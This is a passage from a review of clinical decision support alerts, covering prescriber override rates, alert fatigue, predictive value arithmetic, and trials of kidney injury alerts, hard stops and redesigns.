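A doctor and a pharmacist first looked for drug pairs too dangerous to combine, such as sildenafil (Viagra) and the heart drug nitroglycerin, which together can cause a sharp fall in blood pressure. By this test, 338 of the overrides (68.2 percent) were appropriate and 158 were not. The most common dangers in the inappropriate overrides were a severe fall in blood pressure (45 cases), serotonin syndrome (34), and harm to the heart (26). Serotonin syndrome is a toxic reaction that some antidepressants can cause. Because the test relied mainly on the drugs involved, it may have counted some carefully considered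 exceptions as mistakes.

The researchers then checked the patient records for the 338 appropriate overrides. In 121 of these cases, the prescriber had chosen "will monitor as recommended". A test counted as monitoring if someone ordered it within a set time, such as two weeks for digoxin levels or 12 weeks for lithium. Only 43 of the 121 patients (35.5 percent) got the monitoring. Prescribers who said they would adjust the dose did so in 21 of 35 cases. Overall, the intended action followed in 214 cases, or 63 percent of the appropriate overrides but only 43 percent of the full sample.

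Some patients may have been tested outside this hospital network, so the true monitoring rate could be higher, but the gap is still large. An override that depends on a blood test is safe only if the test is done. Staff physicians carried out the intended action in 47 percent of their appropriate overrides, compared with 83 percent for nurses, although the sample included only nine nurses.

### Reasons from a menu

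The Harvard results also show how little a prescriber's stated reason can reveal. In 80 of the 496 cases, the prescriber chose "other" and typed nothing, but the researchers found a possible reason in the patient's notes for 70 of those 80. Prescribers who said they would monitor the patient usually didn't.

Doctors at the Saudi hospital mostly chose the same menu options: "will monitor as recommended" for 33.0 percent of overrides, "will adjust the dose as recommended" for 27.1 percent and "the patient has already tolerated the combination" for 25.7 percent. Alanazi and colleagues took these answers as evidence that doctors were ready to deal with the consequences of many interactions. They didn't check whether doctors followed through on the monitoring or dose changes, and given the Harvard results, it would be unwise to assume that doctors did.

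In Alabama, the most common override reason was "interaction noted, will take precautions". Doctors there told the researchers that they see so many false alarms that they have come to expect them, and that they pick a meaningless reason, such as the default option. These were informal conversations, so they don't show how common the habit is.

Some overrides only postpone a decision. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* describes an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Clinicians overrode it 742 times out of 1,243. Their most common reason was that they would repeat the blood pressure measurement, a reasonable step before changing treatment. Others wrote that the patient couldn't tolerate the recommended drug or that another doctor was responsible for the decision.

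Not all overrides are reflexive. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* covers 102,887 alerts in an emergency department. Doctors there overrode 57 percent of alerts for the most severely ill patients and 69 percent for the least severely ill. Trainees overrode 64 percent of alerts, and senior doctors overrode 56 percent. If doctors had dismissed every alert unread, the override rate would probably have varied little with the patient's condition. Explaining why doctors override alerts, including whether the number of alerts contributes, requires separate evidence.

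### Clicks and care

Accepting an alert is not necessarily good care. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* is unusual in examining both accepted and overridden alerts. Its reviewers read the records behind 200 alerts that doctors overrode and 182 that they did not, all for 20 drugs whose alerts doctors often dismissed. They found only 28 of the 382 alerts clinically relevant, so at least 154 of the 182 alerts that doctors did not override had no clinical relevance. Van der Sijs and colleagues point out that cancelling an order because of a mistaken alert can itself be a medication error.

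Overriding an alert doesn't always change what the patient receives. In the Boston intensive care study, a third of the sampled orders with overridden alerts never led to a dose. Alerts can also be mistaken. When doctors there replaced one blood thinner with another, the system sometimes treated the old drug as still active and warned about taking both. Doctors were right to override these alerts because the patient was never going to take the two drugs together.

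Reviewers have time to read the whole record, which may include test results that arrived after the order. A prescriber with a queue of patients lacked that time and those later results, but may have discussed the risk with the patient or a specialist without writing it down. Hindsight can make an override look worse than it was, and missing notes can hide the reasoning behind it, so the net effect on the published error rates is hard to predict.

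### How often does harm follow?

Van der Sijs and colleagues found three studies that looked for injuries after overrides. Adverse events followed 2.3, 2.5 and 6 percent of overrides. The 6 percent figure came from a study of allergy alerts, in which reviewers judged none of the events preventable. A patient can therefore be harmed after a justified override, for example when no safer drug would treat the illness.

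The Boston intensive care study is the most detailed attempt to link patient harm to whether an override was appropriate. Clinicians in six units overrode 88.5 percent of 24,231 alerts between July 2016 and April 2017. The researchers chose 2,448 of these overrides for review, favouring common, clinically important types of alert, and two pharmacists judged 81.6 percent of them appropriate. Separate reviewers, who did not know the pharmacists' judgments, looked for adverse drug events among patients who had received the drug.

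The 2020 review reports the results as 16.5 adverse drug events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. These figures are simple averages of the rates for the five alert types, so a type with few cases counts as much as a common one. The contrast holds without this averaging, since the rates for interaction alerts alone, which made up most of the sample, were 11.4 and 2.0. After adjustment for age, sex and severity of illness, the odds of an adverse event were about six times higher after an inappropriate override. Inappropriate overrides were also associated with an extra 2.25 days in intensive care.

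This is good evidence that reviewers can tell risky overrides from safer ones, but weaker evidence that the overrides caused the harm. The researchers found 56 adverse events after 1,636 overrides, and 52 of the events were only possibly caused by drugs. Confusion in an intensive care patient, for instance, may come from a sedative or from the illness. Many of the events were abnormal heart tracings rather than symptoms.

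The cause of the one life-threatening event was hard to establish. Doctors overrode an alert and prescribed trazodone, a sedating antidepressant, to a patient taking the HIV drug ritonavir. The patient was also receiving a third drug, for agitation. The patient's heart stopped, and the patient died a few days later. But the patient's heart tracing had been abnormal on admission, before the new drugs, and the reviewers classed the event as only possibly related to the override.

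An earlier study of intensive care overrides had similar results, with even fewer cases. AHRQ PSNet's *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (2017) reports seven adverse drug events, which were more likely after mistaken overrides. Wong and colleagues found no harm after 43 overrides of alerts for drug pairs that doctors should not combine, but with so few cases, the true rate of harm could be as high as about 7 percent.

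Most overrides, including mistaken ones, lead to no observed harm. Even a low rate of harm can matter in a large hospital, though. Clinicians at one institution overrode nearly 340,000 alerts in three years, according to AHRQ PSNet. If 0.8 percent of those overrides led to preventable harm, a rate that van der Sijs and colleagues report from another study, that would mean about 2,700 cases. This figure is only an illustration, because the rate came from a different group of patients.

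Harm is also easy to miss. Only five of the 44 studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed measured what happened to patients. Even in the Boston study, the researchers followed patients only until they left hospital. A small share of the overridden interaction alerts in that study involved simvastatin, a cholesterol drug that can damage muscle when another medicine slows its breakdown. The researchers expected this damage to take longer to appear than a typical stay in intensive care.

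## Do too many alerts cause the overrides?

The overrides are partly caused by too many alerts. Doctors respond less when they receive more alerts, and some of the drop seems to be a real loss of attention. But most alerts don't call for any change in the patient's care, so override rates would be high even if doctors read every alert carefully.

"Alert fatigue" is the usual explanation for overrides, but people use the phrase for different things. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two. Overload means that doctors have too much to sort through and too little time or attention to pick out the alerts that matter. Desensitisation means that doctors respond less to an alert as they keep seeing it. Reasonable dismissal is a rival explanation that involves no fatigue, in which doctors override most alerts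 because most are not worth acting on.

All three can operate in the same hospital, but they predict different things.

| Explanation | When acceptance should fall | What should raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Overload | When alerts arrive together, patients are complicated or the doctor is rushed | Fewer alerts and less work at once |
| Desensitisation | After weeks or months of seeing the same alerts | Retiring old alerts or changing how they look |
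| Reasonable dismissal | When a larger share of alerts is irrelevant | More accurate alerts |

The cause of the overrides matters to patients because overloaded or desensitised doctors miss correct alerts along with irrelevant ones. A doctor who reads each alert and dismisses only the irrelevant ones can have a high override rate without missing a correct alert.

### How rare dangers produce mostly false alarms

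The case for reasonable dismissal starts with arithmetic. An alert's positive predictive value (PPV) depends on its sensitivity, its specificity and the base rate, which is the share of orders that are dangerous. Dividing true alerts by all alerts gives:

PPV = (base rate × sensitivity) ÷ (base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × (1 − specificity))

Suppose doctors sign 10,000 orders, of which 50 are dangerous, and the rule has a sensitivity and specificity of 90 percent. It catches 45 of the 50 dangerous orders. It also flags 10 percent of the 9,950 harmless ones, or 995. Doctors see 1,040 alerts, and only about 4 percent of them are correct. The table shows the effect of changing one number at a time.

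| Change to the example | True alerts | False alerts | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 995 | 4% |
| Sensitivity rises to 99% | about 50 | 995 | 5% |
| Specificity rises to 99% | 45 | about 100 | 31% |
| Dangerous orders rise to 500 | 450 | 950 | 32% |

Better specificity helps a great deal, while better sensitivity barely helps because it adds about five true alerts to a thousand others. But loosening a rule to catch more dangers usually makes it flag more harmless orders too, and designers who fear blame for a missed danger have a reason to loosen it.

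Real alerts tend to have a higher PPV than the 4 percent in the example, but most are still false alarms. *Quality of Decision Support in Computerized Provider Order Entry* (Carli, Fahrni and colleagues, 2018) collected accuracy figures from 17 studies published between 1998 and 2015. Most PPVs were between 20 and 40 percent. PPVs ranged from 1.6 to 48 percent for drug interaction alerts and from 8 to 13.8 percent for dose alerts. Alerts that compared a drug with the patient's laboratory results had the highest PPV, 83 percent, but the lowest for that type was 2.3 percent.

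These figures can account for much of the override rate without any fatigue. If alerts have a PPV of 30 percent, a doctor who judged every alert perfectly would override 70 percent of them. O'Sullivan and colleagues estimated a pooled override rate of 79.8 percent for interaction alerts. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different hospitals and researchers disagree about which alerts count as relevant.

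It is harder to say whether dismissing alerts unread is reasonable. Suppose it takes 10 seconds to read an alert properly. Reading all 1,040 alerts in the example would take just under three hours and find 45 dangerous orders, or about four minutes for each one. That is worth the time if the danger is serious bleeding that the doctor would otherwise have missed. But a doctor who sees 20 of these alerts will find, on average, fewer than one that is correct. Dismissing alerts unread can therefore seem sensible to each doctor even when it is a bad policy for the hospital.

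Another possibility, raised by Ancker and colleagues, is probability matching, in which people respond to a signal about as often as it proves worthwhile. Human factors research in other settings has long found that false alarms make people less responsive to all alarms. A doctor who learned to act on 4 percent of the alerts in the example, without distinguishing the dangerous orders from the rest, would catch only about two of the 45 dangerous orders.

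### Why a high override rate doesn't prove fatigue

Researchers have few measures of alert fatigue besides override rates. In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) searched 22 systematic reviews for definitions precise enough to establish whether alert fatigue was present, and found only one. That definition used the number of alerts as a stand-in for fatigue, so a study that adopts it can't test whether large numbers of alerts cause fatigue. Only three of the 22 reviews reported how many overrides were appropriate or inappropriate.

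Ray and colleagues explain why the override rate alone can be misleading. If doctors dismissed alerts regardless of content, override rates should be similar for every type of alert, and the most relevant type should have the most mistaken overrides. If the rates differ sharply between types, doctors are probably still telling alerts apart, and they may be underestimating one particular danger. In that case, making that danger clearer on the screen would help more than cutting the number of alerts, which could remove warnings doctors need.

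Override rates can differ sharply even within one type of alert. For example, clinicians overrode gene-based warnings about painkillers much more often for patients who had taken such a drug before. That difference would be very unlikely if clinicians had stopped reading the warnings.

Ray and colleagues propose measuring fatigue as a significant and lasting fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an earlier baseline, after allowing for other influences. Suppose doctors at one hospital override 90 percent of alerts from the first week and are right every time. The hospital has poor alerts, but its doctors are not fatigued. At another hospital, doctors act on 80 percent of correct alerts in the first three months and on 50 percent a year later. They may well be fatigued, even if the overall override rate has hardly changed.

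The proposal is sensible but untested, as Ray and colleagues acknowledge. It also has a weakness when most alerts are false, because overriding a false alert counts as an appropriate response. A doctor who dismissed all 1,040 alerts in the worked example without reading them would be counted as responding appropriately 96 percent of the time. Researchers could avoid this by tracking responses to correct alerts only, but reviewers would have to keep identifying those alerts by hand. A baseline is also hard to find in hospitals where doctors have been receiving alerts for a decade or more.

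### More reminders, lower acceptance

Ancker and colleagues tested overload and desensitisation with records from a network of community health centres in and around New York City. The 93 doctors and 19 nurse practitioners in the study received almost 1.6 million alerts from January 2010 to June 2013. About 1.27 million were reminders of recommended care, such as vaccines and diabetes tests, and the rest were drug interaction and allergy alerts. The median clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year and accepted 19 percent of them. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1 percent of the drug alerts.

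Acceptance of reminders was 30 percent lower for each additional reminder a clinician received per visit. This is a relative fall, so a clinician who accepted 20 percent of reminders at three per visit would be expected to accept about 14 percent at four. Acceptance also fell by 10 percent for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of repeats, which were reminders the clinician had already seen about the same patient that year. Repeats made up about a quarter of a typical clinician's reminders and almost a third of the drug alerts. The number of patients or visits a clinician had in a year made no difference.

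Ancker and colleagues take these results as support for overload, but the effect of repeats fits reasonable dismissal at least as well. They counted repeats because nobody could check more than a million alerts by hand, and earlier research suggested that repeated alerts are often uninformative. Clinicians who overrode a reminder the first time had an 87.9 percent chance of overriding a later copy, compared with 51.9 percent for those who first accepted it. For drug alerts, the figures were 99.9 and 58.4 percent. A clinician who has already decided that a drug combination is safe for a patient gains little from deciding again at the next refill.

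The effect of reminders per visit is better evidence for overload, but it comes from comparing different clinicians, and those who received more reminders may have had patients for whom the reminders were less suitable. Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders, which is evidence against overload. Their acceptance rate nearly doubled for each extra drug alert. Ancker and colleagues suspect that an unmeasured difference between patients, such as the number of medicines they took, produced this result. If so, similar differences could have affected the other results.

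The finding on workload is also limited because a yearly total of visits doesn't show how rushed a doctor was when an alert appeared. A part-time doctor can have few visits in a year and still work frantic shifts.

Nurse practitioners accepted drug alerts more than four times as often as doctors, although both rates were below 1 percent. Ancker and colleagues suggest that nurse practitioners may rely more on the advice because they have less training in pharmacology. If that is right, doctors reasonably overrode some alerts because they already knew about the danger.

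Other studies of alert volume have mixed results. Van der Sijs and colleagues saw no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share that doctors overrode. Ancker and colleagues cite a children's hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93 to 86 percent after the hospital removed irrelevant alerts. The drop could reflect relief from overload, or just the smaller total number of alerts. If a hospital halves its alerts and pharmacists accept the same ones as before, acceptance doubles from 7 to 14 percent without any change in attention.

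Ancker and colleagues also cite two studies whose results reasonable dismissal can't easily explain, because they measured mistakes or forgetting rather than how often alerts were overridden. In one, experts reviewed overrides of interaction alerts for warfarin, and the only factor associated with inappropriate overrides was the number of less important alerts that arrived at the same time. The other was a randomised trial of public health messages, which did not involve treatment decisions. The odds that people remembered a message fell by 41 percent for each additional message per week.

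The median in New York was 3.2 reminders per visit, and many clinicians now face more. *Evaluation of Provider Clinical Decision Support System Adoption Rates* reports an average of 6.48 alerts per encounter, 14.65 percent of which led to action.

### Does response fade with exposure?

In *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts*, Embi and Leonard (2012) studied 178 doctors whose record system alerted them to patients who might be suitable for a clinical trial. Over 36 weeks, the doctors' response rate fell gradually, by 2.7 percent per time period. Ancker and colleagues describe this as a weekly fall, but a trade news report, Health Data Management's *Study: Clinical Trial Alerts in EHRs Have Limitations*, gives the period as two weeks.

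The two-week figure fits the other results better. The response rate fell from about 50 percent at the start to about 35 percent at the end. A relative fall of 2.7 percent every two weeks would have brought it to about 31 percent, while the same fall every week would have brought it to about 19 percent.

Doctors were still responding to about a third of the alerts after eight months. Referrals to the trial fell much further, from about 33 to 9 percent. Desensitisation may not be the only cause, because a doctor who has already approached the suitable patients has fewer left to refer.

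Ancker and colleagues looked for the same pattern in newly introduced reminders and did not find it. Only one of six reminders, a flu vaccine reminder for patients over 65, peaked early and then dropped. The researchers think it dropped because more patients had been vaccinated elsewhere as the season went on. Two others rose slowly before declining, and three had no clear pattern. With only six reminders and 46 clinicians, the study could easily have missed a decline as gradual as the one Embi and Leonard found. The clinicians were also receiving thousands of other reminders a year, so they may have been desensitised before the new ones appeared.

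A larger study suggests that total exposure matters more than how long any one alert has been in use. *Distinct components of alert fatigue in physicians' responses* (Murad, Tsugawa and colleagues, 2022) followed one alert at the University of California, Los Angeles, for 41 months. The alert appeared, without interrupting the doctor, when a patient's questionnaire answers suggested at least mild depression. Doctors could respond by adding a diagnosis, opening further guidance or recording what they had done. The data covered 55,649 visits to 418 doctors.

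The researchers counted all the reminders except drug alerts that each doctor had seen in the previous 90 days. After adjusting for differences among doctors and among patients, they found a response rate of 39 percent for doctors who had seen fewer than 125 reminders and 20 percent for those who had seen more than 720. Other reminders in the same visit mattered less. The response rate was 35 percent when there were none and 30 percent when there were three or more.

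The timing also suggests an effect of accumulated exposure. In June 2019, the average number of other reminders per visit doubled from 0.6 to 1.2. Response to the depression alert then declined gradually over many months. The decline began before a major upgrade of the record system and the pandemic.

This result is hard to explain as doctors reasonably dismissing alerts, since a patient's depression score is just as relevant whether the doctor has seen 100 other reminders that quarter or 1,000. The pattern also held when Murad and colleagues compared each doctor's responses at different times, so it wasn't just that some doctors both see more alerts and ignore more of them.

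But there are other possible causes. Doctors who see more patients also see more reminders, and the analysis did not adjust for the number of visits. Reminder counts also rose as the depression alert got older, so it is hard to separate the effect of total exposure from boredom with that alert. Murad and colleagues counted only clicks inside the alert, so a doctor who discussed depression with the patient but ignored the buttons would count as not responding.

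Even in this study, doctors still paid some attention. They responded more often when the depression score was higher and less often when the patient's record already listed depression.

### How junior doctors describe it

Click logs can't show what a doctor was thinking. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026), in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, interviewed 20 junior doctors at 10 Australian hospital sites between August 2024 and March 2025. The doctors said they sometimes didn't notice an alert, sometimes recognised it from its title or layout and dismissed it without reading the rest, and sometimes tried to work out what it meant and found the effort exhausting.

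The effort of working out what an alert meant was the only thing doctors consistently experienced as fatigue. Many considered quick dismissal efficient, and some said that an alert they closed within seconds had still reminded them to consider something. A fast override can therefore come from a doctor who has understood the alert or from one who has mistaken it for another. Several alert types looked alike, which made mistakes more likely. One doctor said that allergy and interaction alerts took longer to handle because they were hard to tell apart.

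The doctors rarely blamed the number of alerts alone. They complained about alerts that were irrelevant, kept repeating or arrived several at a time, which agrees with the New York results. They also said they were overloaded by things that don't appear in alert logs, such as pagers, emails, phone calls, WhatsApp messages and colleagues looking for them on the ward. Some found alerts harder to deal with late in a shift, when work had piled up, and at the start, when they didn't yet know the patients.

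Desensitisation also had some support. Some doctors began reading alerts carefully again after making a mistake or changing roles, but one said the old habit returned once nothing had gone wrong for a while. Another said changing the colour or typeface would not help for long, because after an alert appears 20 times in a day "you just stop paying attention to it."

None of the three explanations covers how colleagues influenced doctors' responses to alerts. New doctors watched colleagues click through alerts and learned to see them as a nuisance. When an alert went to a whole team, each member could assume that someone else would deal with it.

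These accounts come from a small group of volunteers, and Newton and colleagues didn't compare them with records of what the doctors did. Doctors also can't report alerts they never noticed. The interviews are better evidence of the ways fatigue can arise than of how common each one is.

An earlier review by the same group, *A systematic review of clinicians' acceptance and use* (Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues, 2025), gives some idea of how these influences change over time. It covered 67 papers on decision support in hospitals, from launch to 18 years afterwards. Whether the advice was useful and fitted the doctor's work came up at every stage, so familiarity is probably not the only reason doctors stop using a system.

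### An accurate tool that doctors stopped opening

If false alarms were the only problem, doctors would keep using a system whose advice is nearly always right. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a *Nature Medicine* study of such a system in a busy hospital emergency department. The system, SHAKED, combines several large language models. Over four weeks, the researchers tracked 1,138 patients in two parallel units, only one of which had the tool. Expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate.

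Doctors' use of the tool still fell from 68 to 30 percent over the study, and each additional hour on shift reduced the odds that a doctor would open it by 28 percent. If that effect was constant, a doctor with a 50 percent chance of opening it at one point in a shift would have a 21 percent chance four hours later. Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units.

The hourly decline fits overload best. Nearly all the sampled advice was appropriate, and there is no obvious reason for it to get worse as a shift goes on, so inaccurate advice can't explain the decline. Yesil attributes it to tiredness, but hours worked are not a direct measure of tiredness. Doctors may also have had patients waiting, or fewer new decisions to make near the end of a shift. The fall over four weeks is harder to interpret because it could be desensitisation or the novelty wearing off.

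The study is only indirect evidence about alerts, because doctors had to choose to open SHAKED and had nothing to override. Doctors also had to choose to open the Leeds abdominal pain program, which many users found too time-consuming when they were busy. Accurate advice can also be unnecessary if the doctor already knows what to do. The odds of using SHAKED were about three times as high for radiology consultations, so doctors seem to have saved it for decisions where they expected it to be worth the time.

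## Do alerts help patients, and does making them harder to ignore help more?

Alerts usually change what clinicians do, but only a little, and most trials have found no clear benefit to patients. Alerts that are harder to ignore change behaviour more, but they can also delay treatment for patients whose doctors were right to override the alert.

*Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care* (Kwan, Lo and colleagues, 2020) pooled controlled trials published up to August 2019. The review covered 108 studies and 1,203,053 patients, according to NHS SPS, a medicines advice service in Britain's National Health Service. On average, decision support raised the share of patients who received the recommended care by 5.8 percentage points, but effects varied widely between trials. The 30 trials that measured clinical outcomes found no significant improvement. In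 an editorial on the review, Sarkar called the systems' performance disappointing.

A small change in care can easily have an effect on outcomes that is too small for a trial to detect. Suppose an alert leads doctors to give a drug to an extra 5.8 percent of patients, and the drug prevents one death for every 20 people who take it. The alert would then prevent about three deaths per 1,000 patients. If 10 percent of patients would otherwise die, a trial would need more than 300,000 patients to detect that difference reliably. The 30 trials therefore make a large average benefit unlikely, but they can't rule out a small one.

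Alerts can also have no benefit, either because doctors would have done what the alert recommends anyway or because the recommended care doesn't work. Trials of alerts for kidney injury provide examples of both.

### Alerts for kidney injury

Acute kidney injury is a sudden fall in the kidneys' ability to filter blood. About 15 percent of hospital patients develop it, and doctors document it in fewer than half of cases. Many health systems introduced alerts for it because they assumed doctors would treat it better if they knew about it.

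*Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) tested that assumption at six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island. The record system randomly assigned 6,030 patients with kidney injury to an alert or to usual care. In the alert group, a pop-up appeared when anyone who could write orders for the patient opened the chart. It let them add kidney injury to the patient's problem list and linked to a menu of tests, but did not recommend a treatment.

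The main outcome was worsening kidney injury, dialysis or death within 14 days. It occurred in 21.3 percent of patients with alerts and 20.9 percent of those without. The result is compatible with alerts causing anything from 7 percent fewer of these outcomes to 13 percent more. Doctors acted on at least some of the alerts. They documented kidney injury in 70 percent of patients with alerts and 63 percent of those without, and ordered intravenous fluids for 38.4 percent and 34.8 percent, respectively.

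Overall, 8.9 percent of patients died, both with and without alerts. But at the two non-teaching hospitals, which treated 765 of the patients, 15.6 percent of those with alerts died (59 people), compared with 8.6 percent of those without (33 people).

Wilson and colleagues thought chance was unlikely to explain the gap. If alerts had no effect, a gap this large would appear in about three of every 1,000 such comparisons. Adjusting for how ill the patients were narrowed the gap but did not remove it. The death rate at these hospitals had also been 8.6 percent two years before the trial, so the rate among patients without alerts was not unusually low.

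But the three-in-1,000 figure overstates the evidence. The researchers had planned to compare the hospitals, but they grouped them into teaching and non-teaching only after seeing that results differed. Six hospitals can be split into two groups in 31 ways, and a few of those splits may show a large gap even if the alert has no effect. A test of whether the effect on deaths varied across all six hospitals gave only a borderline result (P = 0.05).

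Equal death rates overall also mean that extra deaths at some hospitals must be balanced by fewer at others. At the four teaching hospitals, about 7.9 percent of patients died with alerts and 9.0 percent without, a difference that could easily be chance. If the results at the small hospitals are evidence that alerts killed patients there, these results are similar, though weaker, evidence that alerts saved patients at the teaching hospitals.

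The researchers suspected that extra fluids had overloaded patients' hearts and lungs, but accounting for fluids did not explain the deaths. Neither did drugs, kidney consultations, the type of clinician who saw the alert or the number of other alerts. Wilson and colleagues suggested other explanations but did not test them. The pop-up may have distracted doctors from more important care, or doctors may have done something unnecessary for fear of legal trouble. Larger hospitals may also have safeguards, such as checks on drug doses, that catch the resulting mistakes.

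The finding is too uncertain to show that the alert caused any deaths, but it is a good reason to test alerts before introducing them. The researchers had not asked patients for consent because they considered the alert minimal risk, and the independent board that monitored safety did not examine the hospitals separately.

### Telling doctors which drug to stop

A more specific alert might do better. In *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts*, Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues (2023) tested an alert that prompted doctors to stop three kinds of drug that may harm the kidneys. The 5,060 patients all had kidney injury and were taking at least one of these drugs.

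Doctors stopped at least one of the drugs within 24 hours for 61.1 percent of patients with alerts and 55.9 percent of those without. The main outcome, the same as in the earlier trial, occurred in 23.1 percent of patients with alerts and 25.3 percent of those without. That difference could be due to chance (P = 0.09), and results differed by drug.

| Drug | Stopped, with alert | Stopped, without alert | Benefit to patients |
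|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-inflammatory painkillers | 82% | 79% | None found |
| Certain blood pressure drugs | 71% | 62% | None found |
| Acid-reducing drugs | 22% | 17% | Bad outcomes in 27%, compared with 31% |

The painkillers are the clearest danger to the kidneys, but most doctors were already stopping them, so the alert made little difference. It had more effect on blood pressure drugs, but specialists disagree about whether stopping those helps.

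Patients had better outcomes with the alert about acid-reducing drugs, but stopping the drugs can't explain most of the improvement. The alert led doctors to stop them in about five more patients per 100, and about four fewer patients per 100 had a bad outcome. To explain the whole difference, stopping the drugs would have had to prevent a bad outcome in four of every five of those extra patients. The researchers estimated that it accounted for only about a tenth of the benefit. The rest may have come from other changes in care or from chance.

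Studies published since then have not found fewer deaths with alerts. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested an alert combined with a bundle of recommended care in a randomised trial of 2,208 patients. Doctors diagnosed and treated kidney injury more often, but patients did no better. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) pooled 13 studies with 41,837 patients. Alerts were not associated with lower mortality, although kidney injury worsened less often. Patients in the alert groups also received more dialysis, which could mean better care or overtreatment.

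### A stop that worked too well

The kidney alerts were easy to dismiss. In 2006 and 2007, Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested a much more forceful alert, in a trial that Bell and colleagues describe. The alert was for prescriptions that combined warfarin with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, which makes bleeding much more likely. Penn Medicine quotes Strom as calling this one of the very few drug interactions "that have been shown to matter."

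The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two hospitals to a nearly hard stop or to the usual procedure, which relied on a pharmacist. The nearly hard stop blocked the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs. The desired response was not reordering the drug within 10 minutes. It followed 57.2 percent of 194 alerts with the nearly hard stop and 13.5 percent of 148 with the usual procedure.

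The hospital's ethics board ended the trial after six months because four patients had received needed treatment late, two of them the antibiotic and two warfarin. None were harmed. The board had at first refused to approve the trial because it thought the new alert was so obviously better that using the old procedure as a comparison would be unethical.

At the usual rate, clinicians would have given the desired response to about 26 of the 194 alerts instead of 111. The nearly hard stop therefore changed about 85 decisions and delayed treatment in four patients. The published result is a count of changed orders, so it doesn't show how many bleeds the alert prevented or whether the delays were worth it. If one in 20 of the changed orders would otherwise have led to a serious bleed, the alert prevented about four. Some of the 85 changes may also have been unnoticed mistakes, since about 300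 patients a year at these hospitals receive both drugs, sometimes for good reason.

### When is a harder stop worth it?

Blocking an order helps when the alert is correct and can do harm when it isn't. A harder stop does more good than harm if

PPV × *a* × harm of the danger > (1 − PPV) × *b* × harm of the delay

Here *a* is the extra share of correct alerts that doctors follow because of the harder stop, and *b* is the extra share of mistaken alerts that delay a justified order.

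If the harder stop raises both shares equally and a missed danger is 10 times as harmful as a delay, the stop is worthwhile when PPV is above about 9 percent. If the two are equally harmful, the threshold rises to 50 percent. The drug interaction alerts that Carli and colleagues reviewed had PPVs between 1.6 and 48 percent, so a hospital that turned all of them into hard stops would probably harm some patients to protect others.

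A hospital can improve the balance by making justified exceptions quick, which lowers *b*. The Pennsylvania hospitals relied on a pharmacist before the trial, and afterwards a pharmacist still called whenever a doctor ordered both drugs. A pharmacist can hear why the patient needs the combination and let the order proceed, which a fixed rule can't do. But in the trial, clinicians gave the desired response to only 13.5 percent of alerts under the pharmacist procedure, so making exceptions easier may also lower *a*.

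### Softer redesigns

Hospitals have also tried to make alerts more effective without blocking orders. They have sorted alerts by severity, required a reason for overriding, removed low-value alerts and sent some alerts to pharmacists. *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design* (Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng, 2019) reviewed research published between 2007 and 2017 on such changes. Only role tailoring, giving prescribers and pharmacists different alerts, appeared to raise acceptance.

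Role tailoring makes sense because pharmacists know more about drugs and can handle a warning without interrupting a doctor's visit with a patient. But acceptance can rise without any change in care, because doctors no longer see alerts they would have overridden. Whether patients benefit depends on what pharmacists do with those alerts. Pharmacists can be overloaded too, like those at the children's hospital who overrode 93 percent of their alerts.

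The most widely recommended redesign is to sort alerts by severity and let only the severe ones interrupt. Penda Health, a clinic network in Kenya, uses a tiered display for advice from a language model. But severity labels usually describe the drugs rather than the patient, so a "severe" alert still interrupts the doctor needlessly when the patient has taken the combination safely for years.

The evidence on requiring a reason for overriding an alert is mixed. *Features of effective computerised clinical decision support systems* (2013) used data from 162 randomised trials to compare systems that had improved care with systems that had not. Systems that required a reason had about 11 times the odds of improving care, but the true figure could have been anywhere from 2 to 64, and the systems also differed in many other ways. In Alabama, doctors told researchers that they picked meaningless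 reasons to get past the screen. Both findings may be right, because it is easier to explain one override a day than 50.

Removing low-value alerts saves time even if doctors respond to the rest as before. But removing a rule that is nearly always wrong may mean missing a rare serious case. Hospitals can also change when an alert appears. A junior doctor told Newton and colleagues that an alert about a patient's resuscitation status appeared when the doctor opened the chart to do something else. The kidney alert in the 2021 trial also appeared when the chart was opened.

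A hospital can also make the safer choice the easiest one instead of showing a warning. Wang (2026), in *Immediate reductions, uncertain durability*, studied this approach in the outpatient departments of a Chinese hospital over 46 months. The prescribing system filled in a low dose automatically and put recommended ways of giving a drug at the top of the list, but doctors could still choose something else. Dose errors fell at once by 39.3 percent, and errors in choosing how to give the drug, such as by mouth or by injection, fell by 46.3 percent.

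These are large reductions for a change that requires almost no attention, but they may not last. After the initial fall, errors in the choice of route rose by about 2.5 percent a month, which would cancel the improvement in roughly two years. The worsening of the trend was no longer statistically significant after Wang adjusted for seasonal patterns. The study also had no comparison group, so something else at the hospital may have caused part of the initial fall or the later rise.

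### Warnings that predict

Deterioration warnings are predictions, increasingly made by machine learning models trained on past records. They have had both the worst and the best results of any type of alert.

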